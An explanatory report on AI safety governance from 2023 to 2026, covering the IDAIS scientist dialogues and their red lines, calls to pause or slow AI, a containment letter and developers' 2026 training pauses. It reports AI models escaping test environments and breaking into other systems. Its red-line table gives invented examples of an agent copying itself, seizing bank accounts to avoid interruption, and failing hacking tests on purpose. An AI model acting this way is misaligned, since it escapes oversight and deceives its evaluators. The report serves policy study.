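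The statement received extensive press coverage, and politicians soon quoted it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, consider it the most successful effort so far to draw public and media attention to the risks of AI. Yet they found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low afterwards, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Rethink Priorities also found, in British polling, that respondents were much less concerned about AI risk than about nuclear weapons or the climate.

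In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Participants repeatedly saw sets of four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction came last of six themes. The researchers had some reason to hope for a different result, since they say early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act. But their test measured what might mobilise voters, and the 2023 statement was meant at least as much for other experts, who had been afraid to speak.

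## What have Western and Chinese scientists agreed on?

The first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) took place in an English country house less than five months after the extinction statement of May 2023. A smaller group met there to discuss what governments and companies should do about the danger. It included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and two of the Chinese academics who had signed the statement, Ya-Qin Zhang and Yi Zeng. There have now been five dialogues, the latest in April 2026, and each has produced a joint statement much longer and more demanding than the one-sentence extinction statement.

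### Who takes part

Bengio, Russell, Zhang and Andrew Yao convened the first dialogue. Yao is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing and, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Zhang is a former president of the technology company Baidu and founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). FAR AI, a non-profit research group, organised the meeting with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series, began as a FAR AI project and became independent in 2025 (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025).

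The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. One funder is the Packard Foundation, an American charity. Its grant listing, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, shows grants of $300,000 for 2025 and $150,000 for 2026. Each dialogue also has local partners, some of which build AI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, co-hosted the 2025 meeting and presented its own reasoning model a few days later.

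The organisers describe the participants as leading scientists and governance experts but do not explain how they choose them. The signatures suggest that they start with people they know. Tsinghua appears more often than any other university, and of the roughly thirty people who signed in Venice, four worked for the Safe AI Forum and one ran FAR AI. Yann LeCun, who ridicules the idea of an AI takeover, is not on any of the first four lists. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told Silicon UK that he found "remarkable agreement" in Beijing, but people who accept an invitation to discuss extreme risks probably already agree that the risks exist.

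### What standing the Chinese participants have

None of the Chinese participants formally represents the government, but several are close to it. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, both signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Two managers from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank that advises on policy and helps set technical standards, joined them in Shanghai.

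The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes China's leading advocates of AI safety as "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea inside a political system until it takes hold. A small group of scientists began raising the subject in the late 2010s, and by 2025 they had helped create a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. On this account, the scientists have some influence over officials but cannot make commitments for them.

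Chinese officials attended part of the Beijing dialogue. The Financial Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took this as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". The endorsement seems real but limited. The meeting could hardly have taken place in Beijing against the government's wishes, but the officials came on the second day, after the scientists had agreed the text. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), they "expressed enthusiasm", which did not commit them to anything.

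### How they write a text

In Venice, the experts spent the first half of the meeting on the statement and then presented it to policy specialists, including former heads of state, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In London, scientists and governance experts drafted and signed the text over three days. The organisers publish no votes, rejected drafts or objections, so outsiders can learn much less about these negotiations than about the arguments at Asilomar in 1975.

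Participants in the dialogues do not have to sign the statements. Tsinghua AIR reported that more than twenty people attended the first dialogue and that some of them signed. The published statement has 19 names. Statements with optional signatures can be bolder than the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, which needed the consent of nearly everyone attending.

The English and Chinese versions of the statements do not always match. In the English text of the first statement, the signers believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but the Chinese text uses a word closer to "will". The English text asks developers to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross red lines, whereas in the Chinese text they must prove this to obtain the regulator's approval. The London signers wrote of "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in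 English, but the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These differences look more like loose translation than concealed disagreement, but treaty negotiators would have to fix them.

### The first statement, and where it was written

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023. Tsinghua AIR gives that venue and those dates, as does a reference in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* puts the meeting at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit in early November, probably because Noema confused two country houses with similar names. The organisers call the meeting "IDAIS-Oxford" and date it 31 October, the day Russell's centre, CHAI, released the statement in *Prominent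 AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), just before the summit.

The signers asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of the companies that make them. They wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also proposed red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, but did not specify what those lines should be. Shutting down every copy would be very hard with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download, because copies may be running on thousands of private machines.

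### The Beijing red lines

At the Beijing dialogue on 10 and 11 March 2024, the scientists listed five red lines for AI. The table lists them as given in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), with an invented example of a breach of each.

| Red line | What the signers ruled out | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself, or create one of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance" | An AI agent with instructions to keep a website running rents a server and installs a copy of itself as a backup |
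| Power seeking | Actions that "unduly increase its power and influence" | A system that handles a company's purchases gives itself control of the bank accounts so that nobody can interrupt it |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increasing anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons convention | A chatbot helps a terrorist group to redesign a virus so that it spreads more easily |
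| Cyberattacks | A system able to carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | A system that receives only a bank's name finds a way in and empties its customers' accounts |
| Deception | A system able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines | A model recognises tests of its hacking skill and fails them on purpose |

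The other four lines depend on the one on deception, because regulators enforce them mainly by testing, and the test results would be worthless if a model could reliably cheat.

The signers' rules on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is *able* to do. A model that could hack into a bank but always refused would still break the rule on cyberattacks. There is good reason to be this strict, since users can sometimes remove a model's refusals. But developers want to sell models that find software flaws so that people can repair them, and this takes nearly the same skill as breaking into software.

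The replication line also closes the "designed to" loophole in the 2017 principle on self-improvement, because the Beijing wording applies regardless of a system's purpose. But its exception for human approval creates a new loophole. A developer could let its models do most of the work of building their successors, as long as a person approved and helped with each one.

"Unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot to judgement, and the signers knew that somebody would have to turn the lines into tests. They wanted this done before there was a meaningful risk of a breach. They also wanted to require developers to show by experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would stay within the lines. Governments would register large training runs and require an international audit as a condition of access to world markets. This condition resembles the NIH's use of grants,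 because exclusion from a market would also hurt a company that had never agreed to the rules. But the NIH already controlled the grant money in 1976, and no comparable body controls access to world markets.

### The Venice proposals

In September 2024, the participants focused on enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three kinds of proposals.

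Under the proposals on emergency preparedness, countries would set up national AI safety authorities and an international body to bring them together. The authorities would register models, report incidents to one another and agree on tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a planned response. If a model in one country copied itself out of a company's computers, for example, the authority there would know whom to tell, and the others would have a plan ready.

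For safety assurance, regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, which the signers define as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue afterwards, and automatic checks could shut a model down if somebody ran it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

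The signers admitted that "we have not yet developed the necessary science" to control very advanced systems. If so, nobody could yet write a convincing safety case for one, and any government that required approval would in effect impose a moratorium on such systems until somebody could. The biologists accepted a similar delay in 1975, when some virus experiments had to wait for weakened bacteria that did not exist yet, although they at least knew what kind of bacteria they needed.

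A government that limits its own developers will want evidence that rival governments are doing the same, but no country or company wants inspectors to copy its models. The signers therefore asked for research into ways to verify claims without exposing secrets, such as independent audits, tamper-resistant records and mechanisms built into AI chips. For example, a chip might record how much computing a training run used without revealing what the model had learned. Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua, also discusses verification in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* and cites 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in British security tests.

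Futurism criticised the Venice statement for being vague about the exact risks. The statement's opening mentions only "loss of human control or malicious use", but its section on safety assurance refers to the more specific Beijing red lines.

### Shanghai and London

The Shanghai dialogue in July 2025 was mainly about deception. The signers asked governments to make developers test their models rigorously, have people attack them to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. They asked states to agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also wanted more research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers would not have to add protections later.

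Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, concedes that much of the statement repeated earlier ones. But it notes an important change from earlier signers, who had placed most of the danger in the future. Those in Shanghai warned that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

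In April 2026 the group met at the Royal Society in London and concentrated on criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The full text of its statement is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signers predict that within a year, people outside government with very little capacity will gain some of the cyberattack abilities that only states used to have, and they add that "some damage is now likely".

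The signers want developers to give trusted defenders early access to a new model so that they can repair software before attackers get the same tool. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds of hacking ability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and put them into a "legal compact" instead of relying on promises. For biology, the signers ask for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and graded oversight of AI models, based on laboratory biosafety levels.

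The London statement describes systems that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and can carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks. By this description, the Beijing red line on cyberattacks seems close to being crossed, if it has not been already. The statement does not discuss this or use the phrase "red line". It mentions loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, only as a future risk.

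### Did the demands become more specific?

They became more specific about procedures and less specific about money. The table follows three demands through the statements.

| Dialogue | Proof of safety | Enforcement | Spending on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Developers show regulators that systems will not cross red lines | Shutdown of the system and all copies | A third of leading developers' AI research budgets, with public funding in at least the same proportion |
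| Beijing, March 2024 | Experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs | Access to world markets depends on an audit | A third of developers' and government funders' AI research budgets |
| Venice, September 2024 | A safety case for models above a threshold | Independent audits, with market access as one possible penalty | A "significant fraction" of world spending on AI research |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory evaluations and monitoring | An international body for standards and verification | Investment in safe-by-design research |
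| London, April 2026 | Tests and delayed release for models with dangerous hacking abilities | A legal compact between governments and developers | Sustained funding, with no figure |

An accountant could check compliance with the demand for a third of the research budget, but the demand disappeared after the Beijing meeting, and the organisers have not explained why. The London proposals are the most practical, perhaps because neither the American nor the Chinese government wants terrorists to have better weapons. It is much harder to ask either government to limit its own most advanced models.

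The signers changed too. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists those for the first four dialogues. Four of the 19 signers near Oxford were based in China, compared with 13 of the 24 in Beijing. The Beijing signers included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Zhipu's chief scientist signed in Venice. Nobody from either company signed in Shanghai, but the co-founder of Stepfun, another Chinese developer, did. Yi Zeng signed the first three statements but not the fourth, from Shanghai, while Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed the first and fourth. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the dialogue that his laboratory co-hosted. He is not listed as a signer, but two of his researchers are.

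Samuel Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. Based on the listed affiliations, no employee of OpenAI, Google or Meta signed any of the first four statements. All four conveners signed the London declaration, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

People stop signing for many reasons, including a full diary, so a missing name is not evidence that somebody changed their mind.

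### The comparison with Pugwash

The Beijing signers recalled that scientists and governments had worked together during the Cold War and "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". Noema draws the comparison with the 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned of nuclear war, and with the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of it in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, co-hosted the Venice dialogue, so Noema is not independent of the project.

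The AI dialogues and Pugwash use mostly similar methods. Both are Track II dialogues that meet in private, and some participants can then talk to their own governments. Pugwash relied more on those private conversations, whereas the main product of an AI dialogue is a signed public statement. A public statement is useful to people who were not there, but it may discourage participants from exploring concessions they could not defend at home.

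Two other differences matter more: who controls the technology and how easily other countries can detect its use. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, and many of the scientists at Pugwash advised those governments. Companies build most frontier AI systems, and almost nobody from the largest American ones has signed the statements. Other countries can often detect nuclear tests from tremors and fallout, but the 1963 test ban still left out underground explosions, which were harder to verify. A training run in a data centre is even harder to identify from outside, so the Venice proposals on verification may turn out to be the most important part of the statements.

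A commenter on Slashdot's report objected that national power, not scientists, produced nuclear cooperation, because the countries with the bomb wanted to keep it from others. This is probably at least half right. Scientists cannot give two governments a common interest, but when one exists, they can work out which promises each side could verify. If Washington and Beijing both come to fear losing control of AI, the scientists in these dialogues will already have done some of that work.

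### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 a broader group met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. The conference page *Fynn Heide* (SCAI, 2025) lists the director of the Safe AI Forum as a contributor. Other contributors came from Tsinghua, the European Union's AI Office, Singapore's digital ministry and the testing organisation METR. The resulting Singapore Consensus is a list of problems that researchers in rival countries could work on without giving up an advantage, and it does not prohibit anything.

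A new edition, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed in July 2026. It groups research topics into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. The section on risk assessment covers how to estimate the chance of losing control of a system and how to build secure facilities for testing dangerous models. Another section covers how to specify what a system is for and verify that it works as specified. Much of this resembles the 2015 Puerto Rico research agenda. The new edition also sorts the priorities by policy area, so that officials can find the research relevant to a particular decision.

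Singapore's main contribution was to bring in people mostly missing from the IDAIS statements, such as civil servants and testing specialists. It is also trying to involve its neighbours. *Strengthening global AI safety*, which gives the Singaporean perspective, describes a regional challenge in which participants tested advanced models against South-East Asian values. But agreeing to a research agenda requires no concessions, so the same person could endorse the Singapore priorities and reject every red line from Beijing.

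### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025, signers asked governments for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. According to Blog Watch's *AI red lines*, that meant a UN resolution or, better, a joint statement by ministers to open negotiations on a binding treaty. Russell, Bengio and Yi Zeng all support the call, so it is partly the work of the IDAIS circle, with broader public support.

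At the launch, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told reporters that companies' own safety policies "fall short for real enforcement". She wanted an independent global institution "with teeth". The Verge Today also reports that Russell was asked how companies could comply when nobody knows how to guarantee that an advanced system is safe. He said they could do so "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe", a condition that the Venice rule on safety cases only implied. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks.

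The call left open which red lines governments should adopt, and its supporters have not agreed on them since. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on discussions in Athens that produced seven areas for red lines. Loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats overlap with the Beijing list. The other four are manipulation and children's safety, AI control of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons, and human rights. The specific proposals had "notable support" but not full consensus. A longer list attracts more allies, but each addition gives some government a reason to refuse. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to negotiate even on its own.

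### Can the participants influence anyone?

Zhang answered this doubt after the Venice meeting, saying that many governments, "including China", had used the results of the dialogues as "a critical and credible source of references" for their policies. He is well placed to know, but he is also one of the conveners, and he did not name a policy. The organisers also point out that the scientists took their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives in Beijing and again in Shanghai.

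Geoffrey Hinton's trip to Shanghai in July 2025 shows that this access can extend to senior officials. Around the time of the dialogue, he met the city's Communist Party secretary, who is one of the 24 members of the Politburo, and a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the loss of human control, the subject of his public speeches, but the official summaries do not mention any specific danger. A year later Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records, but he could have heard the idea from many other people by then.

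The Western participants seem to have less access to their own governments. The policymakers who came to Venice included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, but the organisers' accounts of the five dialogues do not mention a meeting with any serving American official. This is a serious gap because most leading frontier developers are American. Access to executives also has limits. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, met the scientists in Beijing along with other company heads, but his name is not on the statement.

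## Has any call to pause, slow or contain AI work been obeyed?

As far as outsiders can tell, no AI developer has stopped work in response to an open letter. Participants in the international dialogues mostly wanted governments to set limits. Other groups have asked more directly for a pause, a slower pace or stricter containment. Developers did delay several training runs and releases in 2026, but reportedly because of security incidents, their own safety rules and pressure from the US government.

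### The six-month pause of 2023

OpenAI released its GPT-4 model on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include every important developer, the letter said, and governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit, and any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on less powerful systems could continue.

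The signers first cited the Asilomar AI Principles, one of which is that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and complained that this was not happening. The complaint was awkward for the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind, who had attended the 2017 conference. But the principle does not specify how much care is needed, so nobody could use it to prove that a pause was due. The signers found better support in a quotation from OpenAI. It had recently written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models, and the signers replied, "That point is now."

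The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the 2023 open letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signers first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign. The institute told anyone who doubted that a pause was possible to "look no further than" the 1975 Asilomar conference. But the biologists who called the 1974 moratorium were giving up their own experiments, while most signers of the 2023 letter had no large training run to stop. The institute said its request was addressed to "a very small pool of actors".

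It was also unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used in training, so that the pause could cover every training run above a certain size. But OpenAI had kept GPT-4's figure secret, so its rivals could only have guessed the limit.

Few of the signers seem to have expected a pause. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, report the views of 37 early signers out of 143 people they emailed. Almost none had signed with much hope that companies would stop, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were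 wrong.

All the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed thought that AI was moving too fast, and they signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. One of them, Alan Winfield, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. The sample is small, and people who agree to an interview may be unusual. Still, if many signers privately thought a pause was unrealistic, a developer had little reason to be the first to stop.

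Developers did not pause. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini, and when it introduced Gemini in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Google had been doing what the signers asked it not to do. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, and Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signer, announced a new AI company, xAI. Sam Altman came closest to complying when he said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he was describing an existing plan, and OpenAI continued to build on GPT-4.

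Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the letter, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down, though he admitted it was impossible to know.

### A ban, and then a request for tools

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence, which has collected 134,015 signatures, about four times as many as the institute lists for the pause letter. The signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". This is a much larger request than the 2023 letter made, because the ban has no end date. But a company could ignore it less visibly, because the statement is not addressed to anyone in particular and does not specify who would decide that scientists agreed. A developer can also train its next model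 while maintaining that the model will fall short of superintelligence. Nobody had imposed the prohibition by December 2026.

The next major call came on 28 July 2026, when employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which lists 1,171 signers. They warned that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of designing their successors. Progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace this work. One such tool might be a way to check that a training run in a rival's data centre was no larger than declared.

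ABC11's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstates this request. The signers wanted to be able to slow down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The word "employees" is also a little misleading, because the signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement. They could do so without changing their plans, because the signers had asked for tools from the government and nothing from their employers. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at another developer, Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing the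 mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. In June, Anthropic had already proposed a way to monitor and enforce an optional slowdown, according to *AI and Its Discontents*.

### The chief executives agree

On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further, writing in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models become more capable, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay came a few days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (*Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel).

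According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei asked frontier developers to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. He also asked the leading companies, with help from democratic governments, to agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".

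Finally, he wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. A shared duty to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be the hardest.

Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would cost a country little strategic advantage, and compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Unlike missiles, which inspectors can count, the speed of AI progress has no agreed unit of measurement. The argument is a change for Amodei, who had written earlier that authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones stopped or slowed, and that he did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop. The new proposal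 partly avoids that problem because it would slow the race rather than halt it.

Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported the same day that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed that the pace should slow. Altman also promised to give evaluators access to OpenAI. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right", according to Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*. None of the reported replies included a date, a maximum size for training runs or a model that the company would hold back, so they set no limit that the executives could later be accused of breaking.

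Some critics suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, wanted to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, which fits the suspicion because it would mainly hurt the company's competitors. The suspicion fits less well with her call for a law letting the government block unsafe models, which could stop Anthropic's own releases.

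### The containment letter

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, dated 13 October 2026, is much closer to what the biologists wrote in 1975. Over the summer, several organisations had disclosed that AI models had got out of poorly isolated environments and broken into other organisations' systems. David Lie of the University of Toronto, who signed the letter, said the scientists drafted it after talking to people in both AI and computer security (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The letter's 420 signers include Geoffrey Hinton; Bengio; Thomas Dietterich, who won one of the 2015 safety grants; and Haixin Duan of Tsinghua University.

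The scientists made three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should immediately adopt strong containment. At first they should keep these models air-gapped, meaning disconnected from the internet, by default.
- Governments and experts should set up an international body to write standards for less drastic containment, under which a model could have some access to the internet. The body would also keep a record of containment failures.
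- Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, and the reports should eventually become public.

The table compares these recommendations with the recombinant DNA rules.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1975–76 | AI letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers around the hazard | Cabinets, filters and airlocks | Isolated computer environments, air-gapped at first |
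| Making the hazard itself safer | Weakened bacteria, plasmids and viruses | Better alignment, so that models behave predictably |
| Levels of strictness | Four, with examples of experiments | One default for "cyber-capable" models, a term the letter does not define |
| Reports of problems | The lead researcher reports in writing | Reports go to an international body and later to the public |
| Penalty for ignoring the rules | From 1976, loss of NIH funding | None stated |

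In 1975, researchers could justify using a simpler laboratory if their host organism was proven to be safer. The AI scientists similarly propose that a model's freedom should depend on how well people can predict its behavior. For example, a developer might let a well-understood model read public websites but keep a new and more capable one offline.

The lack of levels is a serious gap. Many leading models can find flaws in software, and most customers use them over the internet. If "cyber-capable" covers all of these models, a company that followed the first recommendation literally would have to take its main products offline. The disruption would be much smaller if the term covered only the few most dangerous models.

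*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the signers, from 34 countries, wanted "independent oversight" and thought voluntary commitments insufficient. The letter itself is milder. The scientists proposed a body that would write standards and collect reports, but they did not ask for it to inspect companies or approve models. Compulsory reporting would still be an improvement on the 1970s, when the NIH office that oversaw the guidelines apparently learned of the insulin breach from a journalist.

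Yann LeCun did not sign. According to Reuters, he has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not point to an existential risk. The scientists had allowed for much of this view, writing that one could see the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". A developer who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense could still accept their recommendations, just as many biologists who doubted the dangers of recombinant DNA worked under the NIH rules.

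By December 2026 there was no public sign that any leading developer had made air-gapping its default, and the proposed international body did not exist. Canada's AI minister had suggested a similar body in September, before the letter appeared, so if one is founded, the letter may not be the only reason.

### What developers held back in 2026

Companies did hold back some work in 2026, though mostly before the executives' agreement in September and the scientists' letter in October.

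| When | What the company did | Main reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gave its model Mythos only to selected companies and delayed general release | Its ability to help hackers |
| Early summer | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks | US export controls |
| Early summer | OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers | US officials' concerns about its capabilities |
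| After a July incident | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned runs for longer | Its models had escaped from a test environment |
| August | OpenAI slowed the development of its next model, Astra | Its own safety framework |
| By early September | Anthropic paused training | The incidents |

The pauses at OpenAI are the best documented. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had stopped some training for two weeks and that its "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" were still on hold. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions.) Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

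OpenAI delayed Astra under a written rule. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. Its safety framework, first published in 2023, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model did meet the critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) confirms that some of the paused training was for Astra and later versions. OpenAI then resumed the work with stronger isolation and monitoring.

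These delays probably cost the companies something. Fortune (2026) noted that both were reportedly preparing to sell shares at valuations of a trillion dollars, and that a slower company risks losing customers to a more capable rival. OpenAI also put off its share offering while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News, although companies postpone such offerings for many reasons.

None of the reported reasons for the training pauses is an open letter. The pauses could have closely followed the employees' July statement without being caused by it, because Fortune attributes the statement to the same incidents that led to the pauses. The statement's signers had not asked for a pause. The clearest result so far of the executives' September agreement is the promise of access for evaluators, which may make development safer but does not slow it by itself. The companies have not announced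 any shared limit on the speed of progress or the size of training runs, and the White House accord that several of them signed in September has no formal enforcement mechanism.

Companies kept releasing new models. Astra was in public use by October, and an updated version was out by November. Google's Gemini 4 was available by late October. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after its chief executive called for a slowdown.

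A company that slows down still releases new models, so these releases do not show that nothing had changed. Suppose a company's models had been doubling in some measure of ability every four months, and the company slowed this to every six. After a year, the models would be four times as capable by that measure instead of eight. Customers would see better models in both cases. Amodei had warned that "progress will still seem fast".

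A slowdown also might not show in releases until the following year, because a model that comes out in November may have finished most of its training before September. And a company can release a model while withholding its most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did when it gave only a few partners access to Astra's strongest hacking tools.

Better evidence would be the companies' internal records of when they planned to start each large training run, when they started it, and how much computing they used each month. Outsiders cannot see these figures now. Evaluators with access to the companies' offices and systems could report them if the companies let them publish their findings.

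### Who is asking now

Since 2023, the most prominent calls to slow AI development have increasingly come from people at the companies that train the models. A non-profit wrote the 2023 pause letter with advice from academics, and few people from the leading companies signed it. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees signed a request to the government, and in September the heads of the largest developers endorsed a slowdown. In October, the academics took up the narrower question of how to contain dangerous models, which is closer to their expertise and to the question biologists answered in 1975.

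Unlike a professor, an executive who calls for restraint in AI work can restrain their own company. In that respect Amodei and Altman resemble the biologists of 1974 more than the signers of the 2023 letter do. But the biologists announced that they were stopping and asked others to join them, whereas the executives mostly want their rivals and governments to act with them. Altman did say that OpenAI need not wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

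## Did the statements change what AI developers do?

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 because of a rule in its own safety framework, so whether the scientists' statements changed what developers do depends partly on where such frameworks came from. Governments have also arranged three sets of voluntary promises from developers, at the White House in 2023, in Seoul in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. Developers have kept a fair number of these promises, but it is hard to trace much of what they did to an open letter.

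### Where the frameworks came from

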